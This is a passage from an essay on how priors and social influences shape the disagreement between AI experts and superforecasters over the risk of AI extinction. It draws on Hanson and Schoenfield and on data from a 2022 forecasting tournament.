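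Schoenfield thus accepts that a person may trust their own way of reasoning more than other people's simply because it is theirs, which Hanson finds incredible. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by Tyler Cowen and Hanson, suggests that typical disagreements come from random influences on belief together with priors that favor each person's own reasoning over others'. Schoenfield's view allows that this may be perfectly rational, but Hanson takes it as a sign that something has gone wrong. Her view explains how a person can be content with their standards once they have them, but not why anyone would have bet on those standards before finding out which ones they would get.

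The two positions lead to different advice for someone who meets an equally informed and careful person with a different estimate. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. Unless they have an independent reason to think the other person made the mistake, each should suspect their own judgment and become less confident. Philosophers disagree about how much each should revise their estimate. Some think whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep theirs, though neither person can easily tell who that is. If permissivism is true, both may have judged the evidence correctly, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that either made a mistake.

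A sceptic who relies on permissivism to defend an estimate of 0.1% can't also call 20% hysterical, and the same applies in reverse. Someone also has to show that the evidence about AI allows reasonable estimates to differ by 7.7 bits, the final gap between the camps of 2023. The best support for this is probably Freitas-Groff's exercise with reference classes, in which one person's careful work produced priors 11 bits apart. But many of those classes were poor matches for AI, so the wide range doesn't prove that all the priors in it are reasonable.

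### Where priors about AI come from

Under Hanson's argument, the dispute over AI becomes a question of whether the process that gave people their priors would have given them different ones if AI were more or less dangerous. Evidence can help answer that question.

The people someone spends time with probably influence their prior. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider extinction by AI an urgent problem. According to the report on the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A student who goes to a first meeting at a friend's suggestion and adopts the group's view of which dangers are real would have done so whether or not AI was going to kill people.

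This difference between the groups probably explains only part of the gap. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster were about three bits apart on extinction, and the shares who had attended meetups differed by 33 percentage points. For attendance alone to account for the gap, attendees would have to put the odds of extinction about nine bits higher on average than non-attendees, a factor of roughly 500. The 42% figure covers experts on every subject, and the share may have been higher among AI experts. If it was 70%, the required difference would still be about five bits.

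The direction of causation is also uncertain, as it was in Field's survey. Some people join a community because they already find its arguments convincing, and their membership does nothing to discredit their opinion. A study could test whether the community shapes opinion by comparing people whose university happened to have an active effective altruism group with similar people whose university did not.

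Professional habits could matter as much on the other side. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change tends to work well. Someone who does this for a decade will become strongly suspicious of dramatic forecasts. That suspicion isn't arbitrary, because it is based on real experience. But the experience would have been the same whether AI is going to be harmless or lethal in 2070, so it gives little reason to trust the suspicion on that question.

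Temperament is harder to assess. Hanson cites research suggesting that genes influence general attitudes such as optimism, but notes that others dispute it. The experts in the tournament gave higher estimates for every cause of extinction. This could be because they are generally gloomier, because people who fear disasters choose to study them, or because studying disasters teaches people that disasters are likelier than they seem.

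Some influences are more idiosyncratic. One participant in the tournament remembered a teammate who thought humanity couldn't be wiped out unless God decided to end the world. The organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. One reader of the results suspected that this had kept the experts close to 5%. But everyone had access to the same list, so it could explain the gap between experts and superforecasters only if the superforecasters were better at ignoring it.

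People in each camp often point out such influences on the other. A sceptic may say that worried researchers belong to a movement that rewards worry, and a worried researcher may say that forecasters are paid to assume the future will resemble the present. Both may be right, but neither criticism supports the critic's own estimate, which also rests on a prior shaped by such influences. Showing that a person would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real removes a reason to trust their belief, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

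People can legitimately escape this symmetry if they have learned something that makes them better judges, which Hanson counts as a difference in information, not in priors. Yudkowsky relies on this when he argues that someone who has studied reasoning and practised avoiding common errors can expect to do better than average. But the person needs evidence of the improvement that doesn't depend on the opinion in dispute. Neither camp has much evidence of this kind, since short-range accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk.

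If the camps of 2023 accepted all this, and their whole gap came from priors with irrelevant origins, they would need a common estimate somewhere between 0.12% and 20%. Averaging the log odds gives 1.7%. An advantage of this method is that people who interpret the evidence the same way get the same answer whether they average before or after seeing it. A simple average of the two probabilities gives 10%. The two results are 2.7 bits apart, so camps that had stopped trusting their own priors would still have to agree on how to combine them.
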